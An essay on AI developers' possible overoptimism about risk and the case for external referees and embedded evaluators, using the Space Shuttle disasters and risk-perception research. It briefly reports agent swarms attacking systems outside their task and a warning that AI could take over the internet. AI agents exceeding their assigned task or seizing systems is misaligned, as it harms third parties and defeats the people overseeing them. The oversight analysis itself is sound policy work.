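# Overoptimism about technology and the case for external referees in AI development

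## The argument for an outside referee and the terms it uses

The handful of companies that build the most capable AI models also test them for danger, decide how much danger is acceptable and choose when to release them. In debates about AI oversight, a *developer* is one of these companies, together with the people in it who decide on training and release. The most common complaint about this arrangement is that developers judge their own work, and the usual proposed remedy is a *referee*, an outside body that would judge it instead.

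Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the complaint that developers "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). He drew a contrast with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested against safety standards by independent laboratories, so buyers need not take the maker's word that the product won't catch fire. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), the head of the policy group Fathom and a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, add that the public learned of that summer's hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution was in place to find them.

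As a slogan this is hard to disagree with. As an argument it has four premises, any of which could turn out false:

1. Developers underweight the risks of what they build.
2. Checks inside the company do not correct the error.
3. An outside referee would judge better.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in delay, false assurance and capture.

To underweight a risk is to give a possible harm less influence on a decision than its probability and size warrant. The premise that developers underweight risks requires their errors to lean in that direction. A developer that was merely ignorant would overrate some dangers and underrate others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) attributes the weakness of internal evaluations to limited foresight about what new systems will do in the world, incentives that discourage caution, and groupthink, the habit in close-knit teams of keeping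 doubts quiet and explaining warnings away. Limited foresight alone would not establish the premise, but incentives and groupthink might.

A company full of optimists could still decide well if its safety team or board pushed back hard enough, so the argument also needs to show that these internal checks fall short. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on time. Just Security, a law and policy outlet, gives the example of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which did not stop the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot, although former employees, among others, had urged caution. The example is weaker than it looks because the committee's decisions are not public, so an outsider can't tell whether it ignored the objections or weighed them and disagreed for good reasons. This supports calls for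 more disclosure, but is only indirect evidence that the decision was wrong.

As evidence that outsiders would do better, Brundage and colleagues cite tests that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran on models before release. The testers found safety problems, and the developers fixed them. So outsiders can find faults that insiders missed. The tests don't show whether outsiders are also better at the harder task of judging whether a model with known faults is safe enough to release.

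Even a referee with better judgement could do net harm. It can stop something safe (a false alarm) or pass something harmful (a missed danger), and a missed danger may be worse than no verdict if the approval makes the public less careful. Over time, a referee can also come to serve the interests or outlook of those it oversees, which is called capture. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but accept that some of the costs will never go away, and that careless companies gain an advantage if only the careful ones submit to audits.

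The argument for an outside referee can also start from a rival first premise, that developers take too much risk even when they judge it correctly. Part of the harm from an accident is an external cost, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decided to take the risk, and a company that waits may lose its market to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that the pursuit of profit can push companies into a "race to the bottom" that worsens the dangers of AI.

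The right remedy depends on which first premise is true. A better-informed opinion might persuade a developer that misjudges a danger to change course, but only a rule, a liability or a refusal would get one that already knows the danger, and has its reasons for going ahead, to do so.

### The principle against judging one's own case

The rule that no one may decide his own case is much older than AI. It appears in a Roman imperial decree of 376 AD and later in Justinian's Code, and lawyers still cite it as *nemo iudex in sua causa*. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to a body of experts, the College of Physicians, which had statutory power to punish unlicensed medical practice. He held in Bonham's Case that the College could not be both judge and party.

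Defenders of the rule have given two reasons for it, accuracy and fairness. Madison (1787) gave the classic statement of the first in *Federalist 10*, where he wrote that a man's "interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Biased judgement is the first premise of the homework argument. Corrupted integrity is nearer to the rival, since a corrupt judge may see the facts clearly, although a developer can take too much risk without being corrupt. Thomas Hobbes argued from fairness in *Leviathan* (1651) that even if a man were fit to arbitrate his own cause, equity would entitle his opponent to the same privilege, and the dispute would remain unsettled.

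Courts can disqualify a judge who has a financial interest in a case without proof that it biased him. In 1852 the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, from a case he had already heard because he owned shares in a canal company that was a party to it. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. By the same reasoning, AI developers' financial interest would be enough to justify a demand for a referee, even without evidence that any developer had ever misjudged anything.

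The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the principle that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth" and lists places where American public law ignores it. Legislators set their own salaries, agencies write rules and then prosecute and adjudicate breaches of them, and each Supreme Court justice rules on motions for their own recusal. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable because no disinterested judge exists. Courts then apply the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, sums up with a line from a 1976 ruling, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". Other conflicts are avoidable but worth tolerating, because an impartial judge would know less, or would be less independent or less active. Vermeule therefore argues that it is never enough to point out that someone is judging their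 own case. One also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

The objection succeeds against the slogan, and it applies to AI, where many of the people who best understand a model work for the company that built it. But Vermeule's examples come from government, where legislators who vote themselves a raise must face the voters who pay for it. A company that approves its own model answers mainly to customers and investors, who would bear only part of the harm if the model failed. So the principle can't replace the four premises, but it is a reason to scrutinize any arrangement in which the judge has a financial stake in the result.

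### What a referee is

A referee is a body outside the developer that applies a stated standard to the developer's systems or conduct, and whose findings have some consequence. Several similar roles lack at least one part of that definition, and public discussion conflates them.

| Role | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gives an opinion that the person who asked for it may ignore | A lawyer who tells a client not to sign |
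| Evaluator | Tests a product, or examines its safeguards, and reports what it finds | Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars |
| Auditor | Checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information | An accountant who goes through a firm's books |
| Standard-setter | Writes the standard and leaves others to apply it | A committee that fixes the shape of plugs and sockets |
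| Regulator | Makes binding rules for an industry under public authority and enforces them | A food safety agency |
| Referee | Applies a stated standard from outside, with a consequence attached | A driving examiner, whose "fail" keeps the learner from driving alone |

These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. A food safety agency acts as a referee when its inspector closes a kitchen. An evaluator or auditor becomes a referee once someone, not necessarily a government, attaches a consequence to its report. Brundage told Kahn that without an audit, insurers might refuse cover or business customers might refuse to buy. Euro NCAP is a borderline case. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* notes that it has published crash ratings since 1997 and that manufacturers take part although testing is voluntary. Where buyers act on the ratings, Euro NCAP has some of a referee's power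 without legal authority.

Two hybrids come up often in AI policy. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version of the IVO proposal, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licensed organisations compete to certify developers against them. The article objects that letting developers choose their own certifiers recreates the conflict of interest. It favours compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment.

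### Five conditions

To be useful, a referee needs a standard, independence and power. Locke identified these requirements in *The Second Treatise of Government* (1690), where he explained why people who each enforce the law for themselves end up in trouble. They lack "an established, settled, known law" as a common measure and "a known and indifferent judge, with authority" to apply it. A referee for AI also needs access and competence, because what it judges is secret and hard to understand.

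*Independence* means that the developer cannot reward or punish the referee for what it finds. In *Administrative Law Values III*, Daly quotes a distinction from Canadian law between impartiality, which is the tribunal's approach to a case, and independence, which is the institutional framework that secures it. A referee may be fair-minded and still depend on the developer for its next contract. People also object to ties other than money from the developer. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

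*Access* means seeing what the developer sees, early enough to matter. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the year's worst incidents, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research has a stake in this conclusion, since it is an evaluator and hopes to become an embedded one. The point about timing holds regardless, because a test on the day before release can't prevent harm that a model did inside the company months earlier.

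*Competence* is hard to secure. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science itself, and Kahn notes that developers often hire away the few people qualified to audit them. Competence also requires more than technical skill. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, recounts how Congress put technical experts in charge of studying a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The plan rested on a worry that high costs keep people outside the big technology companies from innovating in AI. Whether costs have this effect is an economic question, and the experts' 104-page report spent only two paragraphs on the problem. A referee that must decide whether a risk is acceptable to society will face many such questions.

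A referee needs a *standard* to make its verdict a finding rather than an opinion. Without one, the developer can dismiss any adverse verdict as a matter of taste, and the public cannot check a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues say auditing depends on having meaningful safety and security standards to audit against, and strong incentives to comply with them.

*Power* means that the referee's findings have consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the deficiencies that testers find. Otherwise, Bogen warned, evaluation may become "a checkbox exercise".

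Evaluators' own demands do not include this last condition. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out detailed terms on independence, expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. These terms describe good evaluators, but none of them would let an evaluator hold back a model. A company could meet every term, publish a damning report and still release the model.

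Locke also warned that a disinterested judge may not care enough to look closely. People are too zealous in their own cases, he wrote, but "negligence, and unconcernedness" make them "too remiss in other men's".

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years, most calls for outside judges came from outside the companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. On September 12 Amodei called for every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He said he was acting then because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Sam Altman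 of OpenAI pledged the same access. Within days, Rubio-Licht reports, Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models before release. By November the White House had brokered an accord that encouraged similar steps, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had proposed writing testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law.

The companies' change of position left open who should judge them, and on whose terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, with a stock market flotation on the way, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level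 access Altman had promised. The September appeals are also hard to reconcile with the premise that developers underrate danger. Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That an executive would say this publicly and keep building looks more like evidence for the rival premise.

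## What it means to underweight a risk, and how one could tell

"Overoptimistic" can mean at least five things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Critics use the word both for an executive who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible and for one who warns of catastrophe but keeps building. If the second executive is making a mistake, it differs from the first executive's.

It helps to write the decision down. Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch something that promises a benefit *B*. There is a probability *p* of an accident, which would do harm *H* to the company and harm *E* to everyone else. Leaving aside questions of fairness, the launch is worth the risk if

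*B* > *p* × (*H* + *E*)

A company that launches when it shouldn't may have underestimated the probability or size of the harm, or overestimated the benefit. It may have estimated all three correctly but given little weight to *E* because other people would suffer it. Or it may have seen that the launch fails the test and gone ahead anyway. An observer can't tell from the launch alone which of these happened. Halving *p*, for example, changes the decision exactly as much as doubling *B* does.

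### Five errors in one programme

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Everyone aboard died on two of them, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. The programme's history illustrates all five problems.

A clear example of a probability set too low is NASA's estimate of how often the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters would fail. NASA needed a risk estimate because the Shuttle was going to carry Galileo, a space probe with plutonium on board. The first study found that such boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. Harry Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA set this record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". Correcting this kind of error takes evidence gathered by someone who doesn't have to accept the client's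 number.

NASA knew before the Columbia accident that foam insulation had come off the Shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the spacecraft on earlier flights. Better statistics would not have saved Columbia, because managers misjudged how much harm a strike could do, until a piece of foam broke the heat shield on its left wing. A study in the early 1990s had already linked part of the risk to the heat shield's tiles with debris from the tank. But *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) points out that one NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles. To catch an underestimate of harm, someone has to trace the damage from one part of the system to the next, or test what a strike does.

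NASA also oversold the Shuttle's benefits. The programme was unpopular and often close to cancellation, so the agency promised that the Shuttle would launch every American satellite and pay for itself. Jones says NASA greatly exaggerated how many launches there would be each year and how much each would save. A safety inspector checking the hardware could have missed this error. Correcting it takes someone who checks forecasts of demand and cost, which few people would think of as safety work.

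Harm to others raises a separate problem because people on the ground, unlike astronauts, don't choose to take the risk. After Challenger, NASA had to fund an independent study before it could get approval to launch Galileo, which carried plutonium. The study's median estimate of the chance of a Shuttle failure was 1 in 78, though it concluded that the plutonium posed a low risk to the public. This shows one possible remedy for an organisation that might neglect outsiders, a duty to assess the harm to them before going ahead, though it doesn't prove that NASA would have neglected the public if left to itself. NASA did not fund a comprehensive analysis of the danger to its own crews, covering every phase of a mission, until 1995.

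Finally, NASA sometimes knew the danger and accepted it. By the time Columbia was lost, the agency's stated risk was 1 in 145 per mission. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* calculated that this rate gave about a 55% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 missions. Another estimate would have added little, because the open questions were whether the missions were worth the risk and whether the people on board had agreed to it. Accepting a known danger isn't an error if the benefit is large enough. Otherwise, only a limit that someone else sets and enforces is likely to help.

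Developers may underweight a risk because they are wrong about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or how much benefit the technology would bring, which fits the premise that they misjudge danger. They may also discount harm to others or knowingly accept too much danger, which fits the rival premise.

Real cases often mix the errors. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA formally classed damage to its booster seals as an acceptable risk, so it seems to have accepted the danger knowingly. But the managers who signed the papers also believed a disaster was very unlikely. The two errors can be told apart if the people in charge, before they decide, give separate figures for the probability of a disaster and for the harm and benefit they expect.

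### Techno-optimism as a doctrine

Being a techno-optimist is neither necessary nor sufficient for making any of these errors. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines the doctrine as the view that good outweighs bad, or will in future, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Versions range from the strong claim that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, with technology enough to bring this about, to the weak claim that good may narrowly prevail with technology's help. Danaher argues that a defender of any version needs four things: facts about the present or future, values to judge them by, a verdict that the good comes out ahead, and a reason to credit technology. The probability of a disaster is one of those facts, and an optimist could estimate it correctly and still conclude that the good comes out ahead.

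A rival definition compares a technology's arrival with the status quo, rather than judging the overall balance of good and bad. On this definition, an optimist thinks the technology's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, make its arrival preferable. This definition is more useful for policy. Someone who thinks AI will most likely improve most people's lives, but sees a one-in-five chance that it will end civilisation, still counts as a pessimist.

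Danaher concedes that it is hard to defend techno-optimists against the charge of irrationality, because nobody, pessimists included, can forecast technology far ahead. He defends a modest version of techno-optimism, in which technology could help the good prevail if people build institutions that select good ideas and turn them into useful things. He counts legal and regulatory bodies among these institutions, alongside markets, democracies and science, so an optimist of this kind has a reason to want a good referee.

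In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) goes much further, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem and that any slowing of AI will cost lives. He lists "risk management" and the precautionary principle among the names of a campaign against technology. He gives no probability for any harm from AI, so there is no estimate to check, but his doctrine encourages its followers to lower *H* and raise *B*. If more technology can repair any damage, then no damage is very serious, and if delay kills people, the benefit of haste is large. He is right that delay can do harm, which is why a referee's false alarms count as errors, but technology cannot repair a disaster that leaves nobody alive to use it.

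Overconfidence about how fast a technology will advance is different from underweighting its risks. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from the early 2020s, traced AI researchers' bold forecasts to a belief that the same methods would work on every kind of problem, and to their long experience of proving sceptics wrong. AI progress has since made much of the essay's own scepticism outdated. A forecaster who expects too much too soon may still take danger seriously, since someone who expects very powerful AI next year has more cause for worry than someone who thinks it is fifty years away.

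People can also miss a danger completely because they doubt that the technology will work. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls Admiral William Leahy, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen suspects that people's sense of danger depends on their training, and that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power ordinary matter may hold, while economists mostly don't. If he is right, external referees would also have biases from their training.

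Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of techno-optimism's "patron saints". One of them is the physicist Richard Feynman, whose *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) is among the best-known criticisms of an official risk estimate.

### What 24 safe flights could show

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is easy to check for a weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of forecasts a year. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, she is well calibrated. Nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the loss of a spacecraft this way.

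Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in its right booster. Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

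The 24 flights without a loss that the managers could point to before the accident were only weak evidence for their figure. If the engineers were right, each flight had a 99% chance of returning safely, and the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If the managers were right, it was 99.98%. The record was therefore 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the record favored neither figure.

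| Record | Its chance at 1 in 100 | Its chance at 1 in 100,000 | Figure it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flights, no loss | 79% | 99.98% | The managers', by a factor of 1.27 |
| 24 safe flights, then a loss on the 25th | 0.79% | 0.001% | The engineers', by a factor of about 790 |
| Exactly 2 losses in 135 flights | 24% | About 1 in 1.1 million | The engineers', by a factor of about 260,000 |

Someone who started out 99% sure that the managers were right, and gave the engineers the remaining 1%, would have been 99.2% sure of the managers after 24 safe flights. After the 25th flight was lost, they would have been 89% sure of the engineers. Both sides expected nearly every flight to succeed, so successes were weak evidence and a single failure was very strong evidence. It would take about 690 safe flights to offset one loss, and NASA flew fewer than a fifth of that number.

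The comparison covers only two figures, and the record up to Challenger is also consistent with a much higher risk than the engineers estimated. NASA analysts later used three decades of flight experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Even at that rate, the Shuttle had a 12% chance of making 24 safe flights in a row. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Managers could therefore grow more confident with each safe return even though the risk had barely changed. It fell substantially only after the accidents had made its main causes plain.

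The 25th flight was probably much riskier than average. The weather that morning was much colder than at any earlier launch, and engineers had warned against flying in it. But this doesn't justify the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, because an estimate of the risk per flight has to include cold mornings if the people who use it are willing to launch on them.

The Shuttle's final record of 2 losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, close to the engineers' figure. With only two losses, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. That interval is also based on a constant risk, but by the hindsight estimates, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and a later change in how NASA applied the tank's foam raised it by about 80%. Even with this uncertainty, the risk was far higher than 1 in 100,000.

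### Finding the error before the disaster

Waiting for losses is a terrible way to check an estimate. Much of the evidence against the managers' figure already existed before Challenger flew.

Some of the evidence about the Shuttle's risk came from other solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the early failures of new designs, which brought the figure to perhaps 1 in 50. He thought special care might get it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

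The objection has some force, since engineers do take more care when lives are at stake. But the extra care would have had to make each booster 4,000 times safer to lower the risk from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA's experts gave the 1 in 100,000 figure without formal analysis.

Near misses can also supply some of the data that a clean record lacks, because they are far more common than disasters. On Shuttle flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never meant to crack. Likewise, any erosion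 showed that the seals were not working as designed. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later statistical analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger, which could have revealed a much higher chance of failure.

Analysts can also estimate a system's risk from the records of its parts. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected problem in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems NASA knew about but hadn't solved.

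Others put the total risk from the engines at very different levels:

- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer: 1 in 10,000
- NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre: 1 in 300
- An independent engineer who consulted for NASA: 1 or 2 in 100

The Marshall engineers may have been closer to the truth than the outside consultant, so this example does not prove that independence improves judgement. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and neither of its two losses came from the engines. If the chance of an engine destroying the Shuttle had stayed at the consultant's 1 or 2 in 100 per flight, the chance of avoiding such a loss on every flight would have been between 7% and 26%. At the engineers' 1 in 300, it would have been 64%. The comparison is rough, because NASA modified the engines over the years and not every engine failure would have destroyed the Shuttle.

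Even a careful study can underestimate a risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study would have predicted at the time. They find a similar shortfall in early estimates for nuclear reactors. A detailed study can add up the dangers that people have thought of, but it can't include the ones they haven't or properly weigh the ones they misunderstand. An honest and competent referee in 1985 would therefore probably have underestimated the risk too, though by far less than the managers did.

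A referee can also overstate a risk, and NASA's experience suggests that this does harm too. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis. Jones blames this decision for the Shuttle's dangerous design, because its designers never had to confront a numerical estimate of the risk. He credits Apollo's safety to the fear that the early warnings inspired. Paté-Cornell and Dillon think the estimates were too gloomy, because the analysts had used pessimistic values for one part after another, and that the mistake discredited the whole method. Apollo's success is consistent with both accounts, and in both, the alarming estimate left NASA distrustful of risk numbers when it began the Shuttle programme.

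### Why managers and engineers disagreed

Feynman offered two explanations for the gap and didn't choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had hardly communicated with their own engineers. Seeing the engineers' estimates might have changed their minds if they were sincere, but if they were protecting their budget, they would have needed a reason to fear being wrong.

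Feynman's account of the engines suggests a third possibility, that standards slipped a little at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA began with a rule like the FAA's, which required test engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine they were meant to certify. When cracks appeared in the blades, officials set the limit at a running time that had already produced a crack, which removed the safety margin. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and the cracks became a maintenance problem. An outsider who held NASA to its original rule might have noticed the slippage without knowing more about turbines than the engineers did.

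The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this kind of explanation after studying the launch decision. As Jones summarises her work, she had expected to find misconduct but found people following the rules. They had seen damaged O-rings so often that the damage came to seem normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Her account explains why the key decision makers went on defending their choice after the accident. It doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 100,000 as well, because nobody had flown enough missions to observe such a rate and get used to it. Feynman's point about funding seems more relevant there, though habit and money could easily have worked together.

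A person's position seems to have mattered more to their estimate than technical skill or loyalty to technology. NASA's managers had to win budgets and keep to a schedule, and they also decided whether to launch. The Marshall engineers and Ullian worked on rockets for a living, yet they were far more realistic than the managers above them, so loyalty to technology doesn't explain the gap. Technical skill wasn't enough either, as the manufacturer's 1 in 10,000 shows. The Shuttle is therefore good evidence that people who decide on a release can badly underrate its danger, but it doesn't show much about people who build technology in general. It also weakens the case for an outside referee who knows more than the insiders, because in 1986 insiders already had the knowledge and needed a way to get it to someone who could stop the launch.

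One part of NASA already worked this way. An independent group tested the Shuttle's flight software as though it were the customer, took an adversarial attitude to the programmers, and treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines. He also reported that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

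## How builders of earlier technologies judged their dangers

The Shuttle is famous partly because it failed, so on its own it can't show that people who build technologies usually underestimate the danger. A fairer test compares builders with other people who judged the same risks, or compares builders' predictions with what happened later. Researchers have tried both, and their results suggest that people with a stake in a technology often see it as safer, but the effect is less consistent than critics of technologists tend to assume, and some builders have worried more than anyone else.

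### Liking a technology makes it look safer

People tend to ban or abandon dangerous technologies that bring little benefit, so among the technologies that survive, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more useful. Most people instead judge riskier technologies to be less useful. They rate vaccines and antibiotics as high in benefit and low in risk, and food additives as the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people take a shortcut, judging both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their overall feeling about it, which psychologists call affect.

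In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, because the researchers expected hurried people to rely more on feeling. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who saw more benefit always saw less risk, and 0 would mean no connection. The average across the items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the rest. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it.

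A correlation doesn't establish cause, so the second experiment gave people new information. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits.

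The effect is only a tendency, and many people don't show it. The passages moved the intended rating in the intended direction only about half the time. When they did, the other rating shifted to match the new feeling in 45% of cases, didn't change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The basic result still seems solid. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication with larger samples, again found a strong negative link between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies.

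In the launch decision from the previous section, a person who likes a technology would set the probability of an accident too low and the benefit too high, and both errors would push towards launching. Builders presumably like what they build. But the people in these experiments were students giving quick opinions about things they had never worked on, and an engineer with months of test data may depend less on feeling. The same shortcut also tends to make people who dislike a technology exaggerate its dangers and overlook its benefits, so an outsider is not automatically a better judge.

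### Toxicologists and shopkeepers

A closer test compares experts who have similar training but different employers. Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things, and many work for companies that make chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a survey by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic first published in 1992, put the same questions to 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The toxicologists saw far less danger in chemicals than the residents did. This alone is poor evidence of bias, because many residents wrongly believed that any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical would probably cause cancer. But toxicologists who worked in industry also thought chemicals less harmful than those in universities and government did.

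The toxicologists disagreed sharply over the statement that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in two later surveys, one in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and one in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The table gives the percentage of toxicologists who agreed.

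| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

In Canada, the industry toxicologists agreed about as often as academics that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, they agreed considerably more often than academics. When the test found cancer, their confidence fell by 26 percentage points in Canada, compared with 13 for academics. In Britain it fell by 22 points, while the academics' confidence rose slightly. This is what one would expect if bad news for their employers biased their judgment.

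The difference between industry and academic toxicologists may have more innocent explanations. Animals in cancer studies receive very high doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists thought that such studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects appear only at those doses. Doubting a positive result is therefore reasonable, but this doesn't explain why the doubt varies with the employer. Differences in background might explain it. Women tended to rate risks higher than men, and they made up 38.1% of the British academics but only 22.9% of the industry group. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of testing products. And people who are relaxed about chemicals may be more willing to work for a company that makes them, in which case the job did not change their opinions.

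Two details of the British survey favour these explanations. First, the academics rated suntanning and alcohol, as well as workplace chemicals, as more dangerous than their industry colleagues did, and a typical chemical company would seem to gain little from playing down the dangers of sunbathing. Second, the gap on the cancer question was much smaller than in the American survey. With roughly 116 respondents from industry and 82 from universities, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten points. The gap ran in the same direction in all three countries, which is some reason to believe it is real, but its size is very uncertain.

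None of these surveys shows who was right. Slovic and colleagues gave the Canadian toxicologists a summary of four real animal studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people agreed with the majority of an American government panel on all four. When experts disagree this much, a company can hire toxicologists who sincerely hold opinions that suit it, without corrupting anyone.

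Having a stake in a venture can distort judgement even when no new technology is involved. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, nearly half of them in retail. On average, the owners put their own chance of success at 8.1 in 10 and that of "any business like yours" at 5.9 in 10. A third said they were certain to succeed. When their two answers were compared, 68% rated their own chances higher than those of similar firms, and only 5% rated them lower.

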